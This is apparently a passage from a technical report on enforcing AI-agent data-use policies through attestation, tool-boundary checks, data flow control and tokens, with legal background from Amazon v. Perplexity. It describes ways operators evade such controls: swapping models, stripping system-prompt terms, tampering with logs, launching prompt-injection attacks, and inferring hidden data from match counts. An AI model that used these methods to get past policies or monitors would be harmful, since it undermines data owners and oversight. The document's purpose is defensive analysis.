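A customer who controls the runtime can get round the policy in several ways. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tried some of them in a simulation in which universities' agents exchange student records. They ran most attacks 75 times, spread over five language models. An operator can change:

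- The model. Nguyen and Husain secretly substituted GPT-3.5 Turbo for the approved model. Without attestation, nothing stopped this in any run, because the substitute simply did the job.
- The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the runtime gives the model. An operator can delete the licence terms from it. In the simulation, models refused to follow a tampered prompt in only 27 percent of runs.
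- The tool code. A function called "open report" can also save a copy of the text. The prototype recognised its approved search tool by module and function name, so it would presumably miss a change inside a function that kept its name.
- The memory. An operator can erase the notes that show how often the agent has opened the report, or restore an older version of them.
- The logs. Nguyen and Husain linked their log entries with hashes, so an edit in the middle shows up. Deleting the latest entries does not, and anyone with the signing key can write a different history that looks equally valid. If the customer runs the log, the customer has that key.

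An operator can also build another runtime instead of tampering with the approved one. Linux users who wanted to play DVDs in 1999 needed a key that only licensed manufacturers were supposed to have, but the capable model that an agent runtime needs is free to download. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, GPT OSS 120B, in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, and it made the correct tool call for 99 percent of prompts when not under attack. Their sample program for two cooperating financial agents is about 50 lines long. Rules built into one runtime therefore bind the customer only if the firm withholds the report from all other runtimes, which requires attestation.

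### Where an agent differs from a player

A DVD player followed its program, so the studios had to worry only about its owner. A language model may not follow its instructions, and Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that the same model can also respond differently to the same input. A customer who intends to keep the firm's terms can therefore still break them. The agent may also follow instructions hidden in a web page or a file by an attacker, which is called prompt injection.

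Restricted text can also leak as a summary or an extract. Few people would accept a summary in place of a film, but a competitor may want only five prices from the market report. Software that checks only where a message is going will not detect them. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, built a gateway that lets an agent send things only to destinations that the user has named or that appear in the organisation's directory. High-risk actions, such as deletions, also need a matching word in the user's request. They replayed attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, and the gateway blocked 523 of the 588 that required an action with side effects. One kind it missed was a phishing link sent to a genuine colleague, because the address was permitted and the gateway did not examine the content. A summary of the market report would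 reach any permitted address for the same reason.

The firm still has more leverage than the film studios had, because its 20 customers are known and under contract. It can cancel a customer's archive password at any time, but it can't recover what the agent has already downloaded. A public website that wants to set rules for every visiting agent has less leverage, closer to what the studios had.

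### Keeping the cloud company out

Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system for companies that run agents on rented servers. They assume that an attacker controls the cloud company's hypervisor, storage and network, but they exclude physical attacks, denial of service and side channels (indirect clues such as timing). Omega runs on AMD processors and puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine, because starting a separate one for each agent took about 18 seconds. The language model runs on an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode.

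The design has three levels of privilege. A small monitor has the most. Below it, a platform launches the agents and checks their requests. The agents and the model have the least privilege, so they cannot alter the code that checks them. This meets the old requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, at least against the agents.

A user checks the system in stages:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the monitor, and the monitor's security module measures the software that loads after it.
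2. The user sends a random number. Omega returns a report signed by the processor, which covers that number, a new public key and the GPU's own attestation report.
3. The user checks the report and agrees on an encryption key with the platform.
4. The user sends a task and a policy. Omega fetches the agent's code and the model from a registry and measures them.
5. Omega returns the result with a further report. This covers the input, the policy, the output, the model and the agent's code.

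Attesting the platform, the model and the agent took about 25 seconds in total. Omega can reuse most of these measurements, and attesting each task's input and output adds only about 0.2 seconds.

The platform refuses any tool call that the policy does not allow. In Omega's policy language, two of the research firm's terms might look like this:

```
read_report :- functionIs("open_report")
               ∧ le(numCalls("open_report"), 5)

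send_email  :- functionIs("send_email")
               ∧ isInList(argVal("to"), customer_staff)
```

The first rule allows at most five calls to the tool that opens the report, and the second allows emails only to the customer's own staff. The language has no term for a date or a duty, so it cannot express deletion after 30 days. The first rule also does not count the times the agent rereads the copy in its context.

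Omega encrypts each entry in the agents' long-term memory and numbers it with a trusted counter that can only increase. If a customer restores a backup, the old copy no longer matches the counter. If Omega kept the count of readings in this memory, the customer could not reset the count by restoring the disk.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against five kinds of prompt injection, including one designed to make the agent email secret keys to an outsider and another to make it buy two guitars instead of one. The attacks succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of attempts without a policy. No attack succeeded when a policy was active, although in one scenario this depended on the user refusing to confirm a money transfer. The hidden instructions still interfered with legitimate tasks. Under attack, GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 71 percent of prompts without the policy and 81 percent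 with it. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the model.

These results are little evidence of resistance to the operator, because the prototype lacked the separation into privilege levels and the tests ran without the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues also used a program for checking security protocols to prove that a user who accepts a report is dealing with a genuine Omega system, but the proof assumes that the reports from the processor and the GPU can be trusted.

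Omega also treats the research firm's customer as the user it protects. The customer chooses the task and can supply the policy. The firm could ask for a report that includes its own policy, but Omega issues that report with the result, after the agent has read the data. To use Omega as a trusted client, the firm would need a way to check the policy before sending any data.

### Proving which model gave an answer

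Suppose the firm's contract allows only a particular model, which the firm has tested and found careful with confidential text. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe a way for a customer to prove which model produced an answer. Their system runs the model in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU. For each answer in a conversation, the processor signs evidence of roughly this form:

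evidence = Sign(attestation key; machine image, operation, random number, H(model), H(tokenizer), H(question), H(answer), H(conversation), GPU report)

H is a hash function, and the tokenizer is the program that turns text into numbers for the model. Anyone who knows the hash of the approved model can check that this model gave the answer. They don't need a copy of the model, and they see only a hash of the conversation.

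The system can also prove which data a customer used to train a model. Training data is often too large for protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the operator could alter them in the meantime. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash every record together with its position i in the dataset and multiply the results:

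hash of the dataset = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n)

The multiplication is modulo a 2,048-bit prime, which keeps the result to a fixed size. The order of multiplication does not affect the result, so reading the records in random order does not change the hash. The hash does change if the operator alters a record or moves it to another position.

This kind of evidence can show that the customer trained a certain model on certain data, but not that the customer did not train some other model on the market report, because nobody would have the hardware sign evidence of that training.

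In a conversation of 50 prompts, the measurements took 4 to 11 percent of the total time, depending on the model. The share was much larger for a single prompt. Llama 3.1 8B took 43 seconds with evidence and 15 seconds without, mainly because the system first had to hash the 15-gigabyte model.

Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that whoever runs the machine may cheat, which is closer to the research firm's problem than Omega's concern with the cloud company. But they too exclude physical attacks, such as those using devices attached to the memory. A customer with the server in its own office could use such a device to forge attestation reports, as in the TEE.fail attack.

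They also don't define a property for an agent's tool calls. A report could confirm that the approved model wrote "send this file to Alice", but not whether the runtime sent the file or to whom. Their design allows new properties, so somebody could add one for tool calls.

### Checking what the agent does

Another approach is to attest an agent's behaviour rather than its model and code. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for research computing centres, where many users share machines and storage. The threat is an agent that runs under a legitimate user's account and reads hidden instructions from an attacker. Ordinary access control does not stop the agent because it already has permission to open the user's files, and it can smuggle data out in its encrypted requests to the language model.

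AEGIS gives each agent a profile of permitted behaviour, such as which folders it may read, which network addresses it may contact and how much data it may send. A small program in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to an address, sends data or starts another program. Every second, a collector on the machine signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier. If the agent has violated its profile, the verifier can have it slowed down, cut off from shared files, suspended or terminated.

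The verifier also compares agents with one another. In one test, an agent left sensitive data in a shared folder and a second agent sent it out. Each agent looked harmless on its own, but the verifier raises an alarm when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon after.

Li and colleagues ran four attacks three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them, typically after half a second. In a controlled comparison, three simpler defences each detected two of the four attacks, and a fourth detected none. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions. Four attacks are a small sample. In a controlled version of the test, switching off any one of four specialised checks let one attack through.

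AEGIS detects a violation only after it has begun. In the half second before detection, the attacks sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That is a negligible part of a genomics dataset, but 519 bytes can hold about 80 words of English, which could be enough to state the main findings of the market report. An agent that sends a short summary to a permitted address, within its data allowance, might not violate its profile.

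The research firm could not rely on AEGIS to restrain its customer, because Li and colleagues assume that the computing centre's kernel, collector and scheduler are trustworthy. A dishonest customer who ran all three could make the collector sign a record of perfect behaviour while the agent did something else. AEGIS helps an operator control its own agents, which would benefit the firm if the operator were honest. Proving to an outsider that the collector is genuine would require running it inside attested hardware, which would bring back the problems of Omega and PAL*M.

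### Attestation in simulation

Two prototypes from November 2026 include attestation among their defences but only simulate it. Nguyen and Husain compared the running model, tool and system prompt with approved versions, which stopped every attempt to replace one. Everything ran in a single process, without signed reports. They also released a software package that sends signed reports between organisations, but the agent's own host produces them, and they acknowledge that the package cannot detect false reports from a compromised host.

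The design also fails when the operator is the suspect, because the organisation that runs the agent certifies which model, tools and prompt count as approved. This protects a university against an employee who tampers with its agent, but a customer who wanted to evade the research firm's policy could approve a version of the agent without that policy.

Ali and colleagues also acknowledge that they used a substitute for hardware, which they write "must not be read as TEE evidence". A worker program presents a code measurement protected by a secret key that the attestation service holds, and nothing isolates the worker from the rest of the system. They tested the setup on 2,000 artificial requests, 1,093 of them hostile. Checking attestation stopped only eight attacks that the policy rules had missed, all involving misused credentials.

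Neither prototype's attestation helped against prompt injection. Models in the university simulation resisted it in about half the runs, with or without attestation. In the other study, 47 percent of prompt injections and 58 percent of attempts to plant false information in the agent's memory succeeded even with every defence switched on. Ali and colleagues caution that these rates depend on how they generated the requests. Better hardware would not have changed the result, because an agent under prompt injection still runs the approved code and model.

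### What a valid report leaves open

If the hardware key is safe, a valid attestation report shows that particular code ran in a particular protected machine. Depending on the system, it may also show which model answered and which policy was in force. This lets the research firm rule out that a customer secretly edited the system prompt or replaced a tool.

Attestation does not show that the model will comply with usage rules. Otsuka and colleagues observe that current methods of identifying an agent authenticate its container and not its content, so an agent can pass every check and then exceed its mandate. A policy engine like Omega's reduces this problem for rules about tool calls. If a rule lets an agent open a report five times, the engine refuses a sixth request however the model phrases it. But compliance with a rule such as "use the report only to compare prices" depends on what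 the model does with the text, which cannot be determined in advance by measuring its code or weights.

The report also cannot show that no second copy of the data exists. An employee may have saved the market report before the agent saw it, or the agent may have quoted half of it in an answer that the customer is entitled to keep. Copies of the agent are a similar problem. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone can duplicate an agent's software and credentials, and that the copies are indistinguishable unless they are tied to hardware. Two attested runtimes could therefore each allow the customer five readings unless they shared a count.

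Finally, an attestation report does not show whether the key that signed it has been stolen. An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report that describes a compliant runtime while running different software.

### When an attested runtime is good enough

The case for attested runtimes, as for attested viewers, is strongest when the customer agrees to use a large cloud company's servers and the firm can check where the processor is. The firm still has to rely on the cloud company's staff and on there being no software flaw like the one in AMD's Milan processors, but the cloud company would be risking its reputation for little gain if it copied one market report.

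The firm can combine different kinds of checks, such as requiring attestation, watermarking each customer's copy, and having an auditor compare the customer's logs with the firm's records. If each check had a 20 percent chance of missing a breach, and they failed independently, all three would miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. They are not fully independent, since a customer with a forged attestation report can also supply forged logs. The watermark does not depend on the customer's hardware, though it may not survive a paraphrase. Additional checks therefore help most when they don't all rely on the same signing key.

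The entire archive is a more attractive target than a single report, so the firm would do better to release only the reports a task needs. It can control that release from its own server.

If the customer insists on using its own server, the firm can mainly use attestation to confirm that an honest customer has installed the right software. That may still be worthwhile, because an honest customer's agent can be hijacked or make mistakes, and the approved runtime would block an email to an outsider even if the customer hadn't thought to forbid it.

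## Enforcing agent policies outside the operator's runtime, 2025 to 2026

The research firm can keep the market report on its own server, much as a streaming service keeps its films and checks the subscription before playing each one. The customer's agent then has to request each piece of the report, and the firm can check each request at the tool boundary, the point where an agent's request leaves its runtime and reaches a service that another party runs. The firm no longer needs to know what software the customer is running, but it still has to decide what to send.

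### How a request passes the tool boundary

In August 2026 Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda published a design for such a check, called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). The owner of the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. Whoever builds an agent can add an agent policy, which can only remove permissions.

Suppose the customer's agent asks for all steel prices in the market report. With OBPE on the firm's server, the request would go through these steps:

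1. Identify the agent. The identity comes from the login, not from anything the model writes, so the model cannot choose which policy applies to it.
2. Translate the request. A program called a connector turns it into an action, a resource and a list of fields, for example "read", "steel chapter" and "product, price, source".
3. Decide. Every request starts out denied, and only the owner policy can make it eligible. Either policy can then still refuse it or hold it until a person approves.
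4. Narrow the request. The software adds conditions to the query and limits the number of records, perhaps to 20 European prices.
5. Run the query. The password for the database stays on the server, and the agent never receives it.
6. Filter the result. The software removes forbidden records, then forbidden fields such as the source of a price, and then masks sensitive text in what is left.
7. Clean up the reply, including error messages, and send it to the agent.

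Millstone and colleagues prove that an agent policy cannot widen the owner's limit:

allowed(owner policy and agent policy) ⊆ allowed(owner policy)

The proof assumes that every request passes through the check, that the connector describes requests correctly and that the agent's identity is genuine. The last assumption is less safe when the customer runs the agent, because a customer with two agents could give the more restricted one the other's login. The firm should therefore put any rule meant to bind the customer into the owner policy, which applies to both agents.

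### What the boundary stopped

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on imitations of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow. They gave 71 tasks to agents based on four language models and ran 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, every agent had six written rules about handling data, and some also had to go through OBPE.

| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and OBPE |
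|---|---|---|
| Protected data entered the model's context | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The final answer contained an exact protected value | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent completed a forbidden change | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the task asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did the permitted work without a leak or violation | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Some scenarios had more tasks than others. With equal weight for each scenario, OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points.

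Without any written rules, 27.5 percent of final answers contained an exact protected value, so the rules did reduce leaks in the answers. But they hardly changed how often protected data reached the context, which happened 55.1 percent of the time without them. That matters more to the research firm, because a customer who runs the agent can read its whole context, including anything the model leaves out of its answer. A second model that reviewed the answers did not help, because it acted only after the data had reached the context.

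OBPE also prevented agents from finishing some tasks. Millstone and colleagues chose tasks in which the policy would usually have to intervene, so this result does not show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. OBPE was supposed to let only five of the 71 tasks through unchanged, and agents completed those 90 percent of the time.

In 1,065 trials with OBPE, four answers contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. The agents had inferred it from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent searched a hidden email field for "@partner", "yara" and "singh" and reported how many records matched. The counts revealed part of the field's contents. A customer could use the same method on the market report by asking how many suppliers charge more than $100, then more than $110, and so on.

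### Rules about how data is combined

The firm may be willing to publish averages but not the prices of a single company. Ordinary access control handles this badly, because a program needs the individual prices to calculate an average. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, proposed data flow control, in which the database checks which records contribute to each row of a result. In their notation, the firm's rule might look like this:

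```
POLICY OVER prices
CONSTRAINT count(distinct company) >= 3
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The database leaves out any result row based on fewer than three companies. A query for the average price in each country would still work, but it would omit any country with only two companies.

Earlier systems recorded the sources of every result and checked them afterwards, which made queries from 20 percent to 10,000 times slower. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) describes Passant, a program that rewrites each query so that the database calculates the answer and checks the rule in one pass. Passant added about 0 percent to the running time on five database systems. Asking a language model whether a query breaks the rules was orders of magnitude slower and did not guarantee a correct verdict.

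The method checks one query at a time. Suppose the customer's agent learns that the average price at companies A, B, C and D is $105, and then that the average at A, B and C is $100. Both answers draw on at least three companies, but together they reveal D's price:

4 × $105 − 3 × $100 = $120

To prevent this, the firm would have to keep a record of earlier questions and compare each new one with it.

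*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath et al., September 2026) applied data flow control to the agent's own runtime. Across four sets of safety tests, the method cut the success rate of attacks from 30–74 percent to 0.2–14 percent. It would help a customer protect its agent against hidden instructions, but it would not restrain the customer, who could switch the checks off.

### Credentials for one task

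An agent that logs in with an employee's password can reach everything the employee can. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys ways to limit this access. Some systems issue a token, a string of data that serves as a temporary key, with only the permissions the task seems to need. Others tie the token to a particular operation or session, or leave the password with an intermediary that acts for the agent.

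Tokens called macaroons let an agent pass on part of its access without asking the firm for a new token. Each one carries a signature, and adding a restriction replaces the signature:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, added restriction)

HMAC is a keyed hash, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The firm might issue a token that gives access to the market report until six o'clock. The customer's main agent can add the restriction "steel chapter only" and pass the new token to a sub-agent. The sub-agent cannot remove the restriction because it cannot recover the old signature. The firm can check the token by recalculating the whole chain of signatures from the original key.

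This limits the damage if hidden instructions take over the sub-agent. The customer can still give the main agent's token to somebody else, although requests made with it would count against the customer. When a token expires, the agent can no longer fetch data, but it keeps the data it has already fetched. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can outlast the permission under which the agent obtained it, and that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it on.

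### Data spaces and the authors of their policies

The firm could also withhold the document and have its own software answer questions about it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes one such system, DAVE, in which a language model on the provider's side answers questions about the documents. Its developers treat the model's instructions as advisory and do not guarantee that it will never reveal a sensitive passage. A fixed menu of database queries would be less flexible, but the firm could check every possible output field in advance.

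Lee and Lee, who work at a South Korean trade network, study data spaces, in which organisations exchange data under machine-readable contracts. Each organisation runs a connector, different in function from the one in OBPE, that checks whether a transfer may take place. The contract may also require the recipient to anonymise the data or delete it after 30 days, but the usual connector does neither and relies on the recipient being a company that can be sued.

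Lee and Lee added a gateway that turns such duties into operations on the data. In 105 test cases with certificates of origin, the gateway always kept the names of exporters and customers from reaching the model. The names would have reached it every time if the duty had only been written in the model's instructions. The gateway failed in all seven further cases where the protected value was outside its named field, such as in free text or a scan. A market report is largely free text, so the firm would have to put its prices into a database before the gateway could protect them.

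Lee and Lee were more worried about who writes the rules. Companies have begun to use agents to draft data-space policies and to label fields as public or confidential. The agent reads the company's data to do this, so an attacker could hide instructions in a column name. If the agent then relabels "customer name" from confidential to public, the rule "anonymise confidential fields" no longer protects the name, even though the rule itself hasn't changed.

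To measure this, they made 90 single changes to a policy or its labels and compared the effects on 344,512 possible requests. Of these changes, 75 altered what recipients could or had to do, including all six that only relabelled a field. A program that looked for loosened rules in the policy text missed all six. Under a narrow definition of loosening, it also missed 33 of the 69 text changes that had an effect.

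They conclude that an agent may draft a policy but a human must approve it before it takes effect, and that changing a label needs the same scrutiny as changing a rule. They estimate that a central office would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations. Approvers can still make mistakes, especially when they have many drafts to read.

### Marked copies and logs

OBPE, data flow control, task-limited tokens and query answering do not govern what the customer does with an answer once the firm has returned it. The firm can still try to find out about a breach.

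The firm could mark the figures in each customer's copy. If it can round each of five prices up or down without misleading anyone, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 20 customers a different one. The marks can survive when an agent rewrites the text, as long as it repeats the numbers exactly. But a summary that quotes only three of the five prices shows one of 2³ = 8 patterns, which on average fits 2.5 customers. As with other watermarks, customers who compare their copies can find the marks and change them. If the report stays on the server, the firm can mark each answer differently and use a leak to tell roughly when the agent obtained it.

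The customer can falsify a log it keeps itself, but not the firm's record of requests. The firm, however, can alter that record and might invent a sixth reading to claim a penalty. If the customer digitally signs every request with its own key, the firm cannot invent one, and the customer cannot easily deny one it made. The firm's log still doesn't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the server.

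### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

If the firm finds a breach, it has to rely on its contract or on the law. Amazon tested both against an agent it did not run, the assistant in the AI company Perplexity's Comet browser. Once the user logs in to Amazon, the assistant can find products and order them. According to a court's description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes pictures of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Perplexity therefore also receives what the user sees on Amazon.

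Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, and it told Perplexity that its agent, Comet, was not welcome. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation, made in its complaint, that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon sued on 4 November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone. Perplexity responded that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor.

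A district judge sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy all the Amazon data the agents had obtained. Only Perplexity could have deleted the data. The order did not lead to any deletion, because the appeals court suspended it while considering the case.

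On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the order. The federal law against hacking punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. The court let the ruling stand on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

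On 21 September, Amazon changed its approach and filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The appeals court had ruled only on the temporary order, so it was still undecided whether a website can keep out an agent sent by its own customer.

The ruling is less of a problem for the research firm than for Amazon. If the customer is responsible for what its agent does, the firm can hold the customer to their contract. Amazon also has terms of service with its shoppers, but it would have to enforce them against the people who buy from it. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, notes in comments on McCarthy's article that such terms could also get people into serious legal trouble if they don't check the rules of every site they visit.

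### How an agent identifies itself

A browser identifies itself to a website in a short line of text sent with each request, and any program can easily send the same line. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking* reports Amazon's allegation that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. The site has no simple way to check such a claim, because the agent works in the user's own browser with the user's account.

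An agent that does not identify itself may be blocked later, if the site finds out. Amazon says that Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, does not identify itself while browsing either. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. On 20 September Amazon began blocking the assistant, and Constantin reports that users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had accepted. Perplexity's experience suggests that such a block may not last.

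Zhou and Zhang describe proposals to link an agent to its user and its permissions through an identity protocol. A website could then check a signature instead of relying on unverified text. The signature shows who vouches for the agent but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the site's rules. It also does little to stop an agent that omits the signature and passes for a human shopper, unless the site turns away every visitor without one. Agents have a reason to identify themselves only if sites treat them better when they do.

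The research firm doesn't have this difficulty, because it requires a customer's login for all access. An agent that pretended to be a person would gain nothing, since its requests would count against the same allowance.

### The market report's three rules

The firm's licence allows five readings, forbids passing the report on and requires deletion after 30 days. The firm can enforce some of these rules by preventing breaches, but it can only observe breaches of others. For the rest, it relies on the customer's promise.

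| Rule | File released to the customer | Report kept on the firm's server |
|---|---|---|
| Five readings | Promised | Prevented, if a reading means a request to the server |
| No passing on | Detected if a marked copy turns up, otherwise promised | Prevented for anything the firm has not sent; for answers, detected or promised |
| Deletion after 30 days | Promised | The firm ends access itself; for answers, promised |

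Once the firm has released the file, a customer can restore a backup to reset the viewer's count, copy the decrypted text, and keep copies that don't appear in any deletion log. An attested runtime on a cloud company's server could enforce the count better, if the customer agreed to use it.

On the server, the firm first has to decide what counts as a reading. It can count requests, but not how often the agent's model processes an answer already in its context. It might allow five requests, each returning at most 300 words. A customer could then obtain 1,500 words of a 12,000-word report, or an eighth. Eight customers who shared their answers could in principle assemble the whole report, so the limit protects it only as long as few customers cooperate.

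The count must also stay correct when several agents send requests at once, so the server must record the requests one at a time, as in the shared ledger that Wei and Xiong proposed. The server must also recognise repeated requests, because an agent whose connection failed may ask again for an answer that never arrived. It can number each request and, if the request is repeated, return the same answer without counting it twice. Millstone and colleagues designed a rule for OBPE that depends on such a count, but did not include it in the version they tested.

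The ban on passing the report on becomes easier to enforce, because the customer never has the complete report. The customer's agent can fetch the five prices it needs and compare them with the customer's own sales figures, which stay on the customer's machine. The agent can also forward those prices to a competitor, but if they turn up there, the firm can compare the marks with its log to narrow down the suspects. The customer loses some privacy, since the firm can see from the agent's questions which products the customer is interested in.

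After 30 days the firm can stop answering, but it cannot delete the answers it has already given. Even an honest customer may find it hard to delete them. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) explain in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that the databases agents commonly use for memory often only mark an entry as deleted, and that permanently removing it takes a further, resource-intensive step. If the customer has trained a model on the answers, the prices may also be in the model's weights, and deleting the original text does not change those weights.
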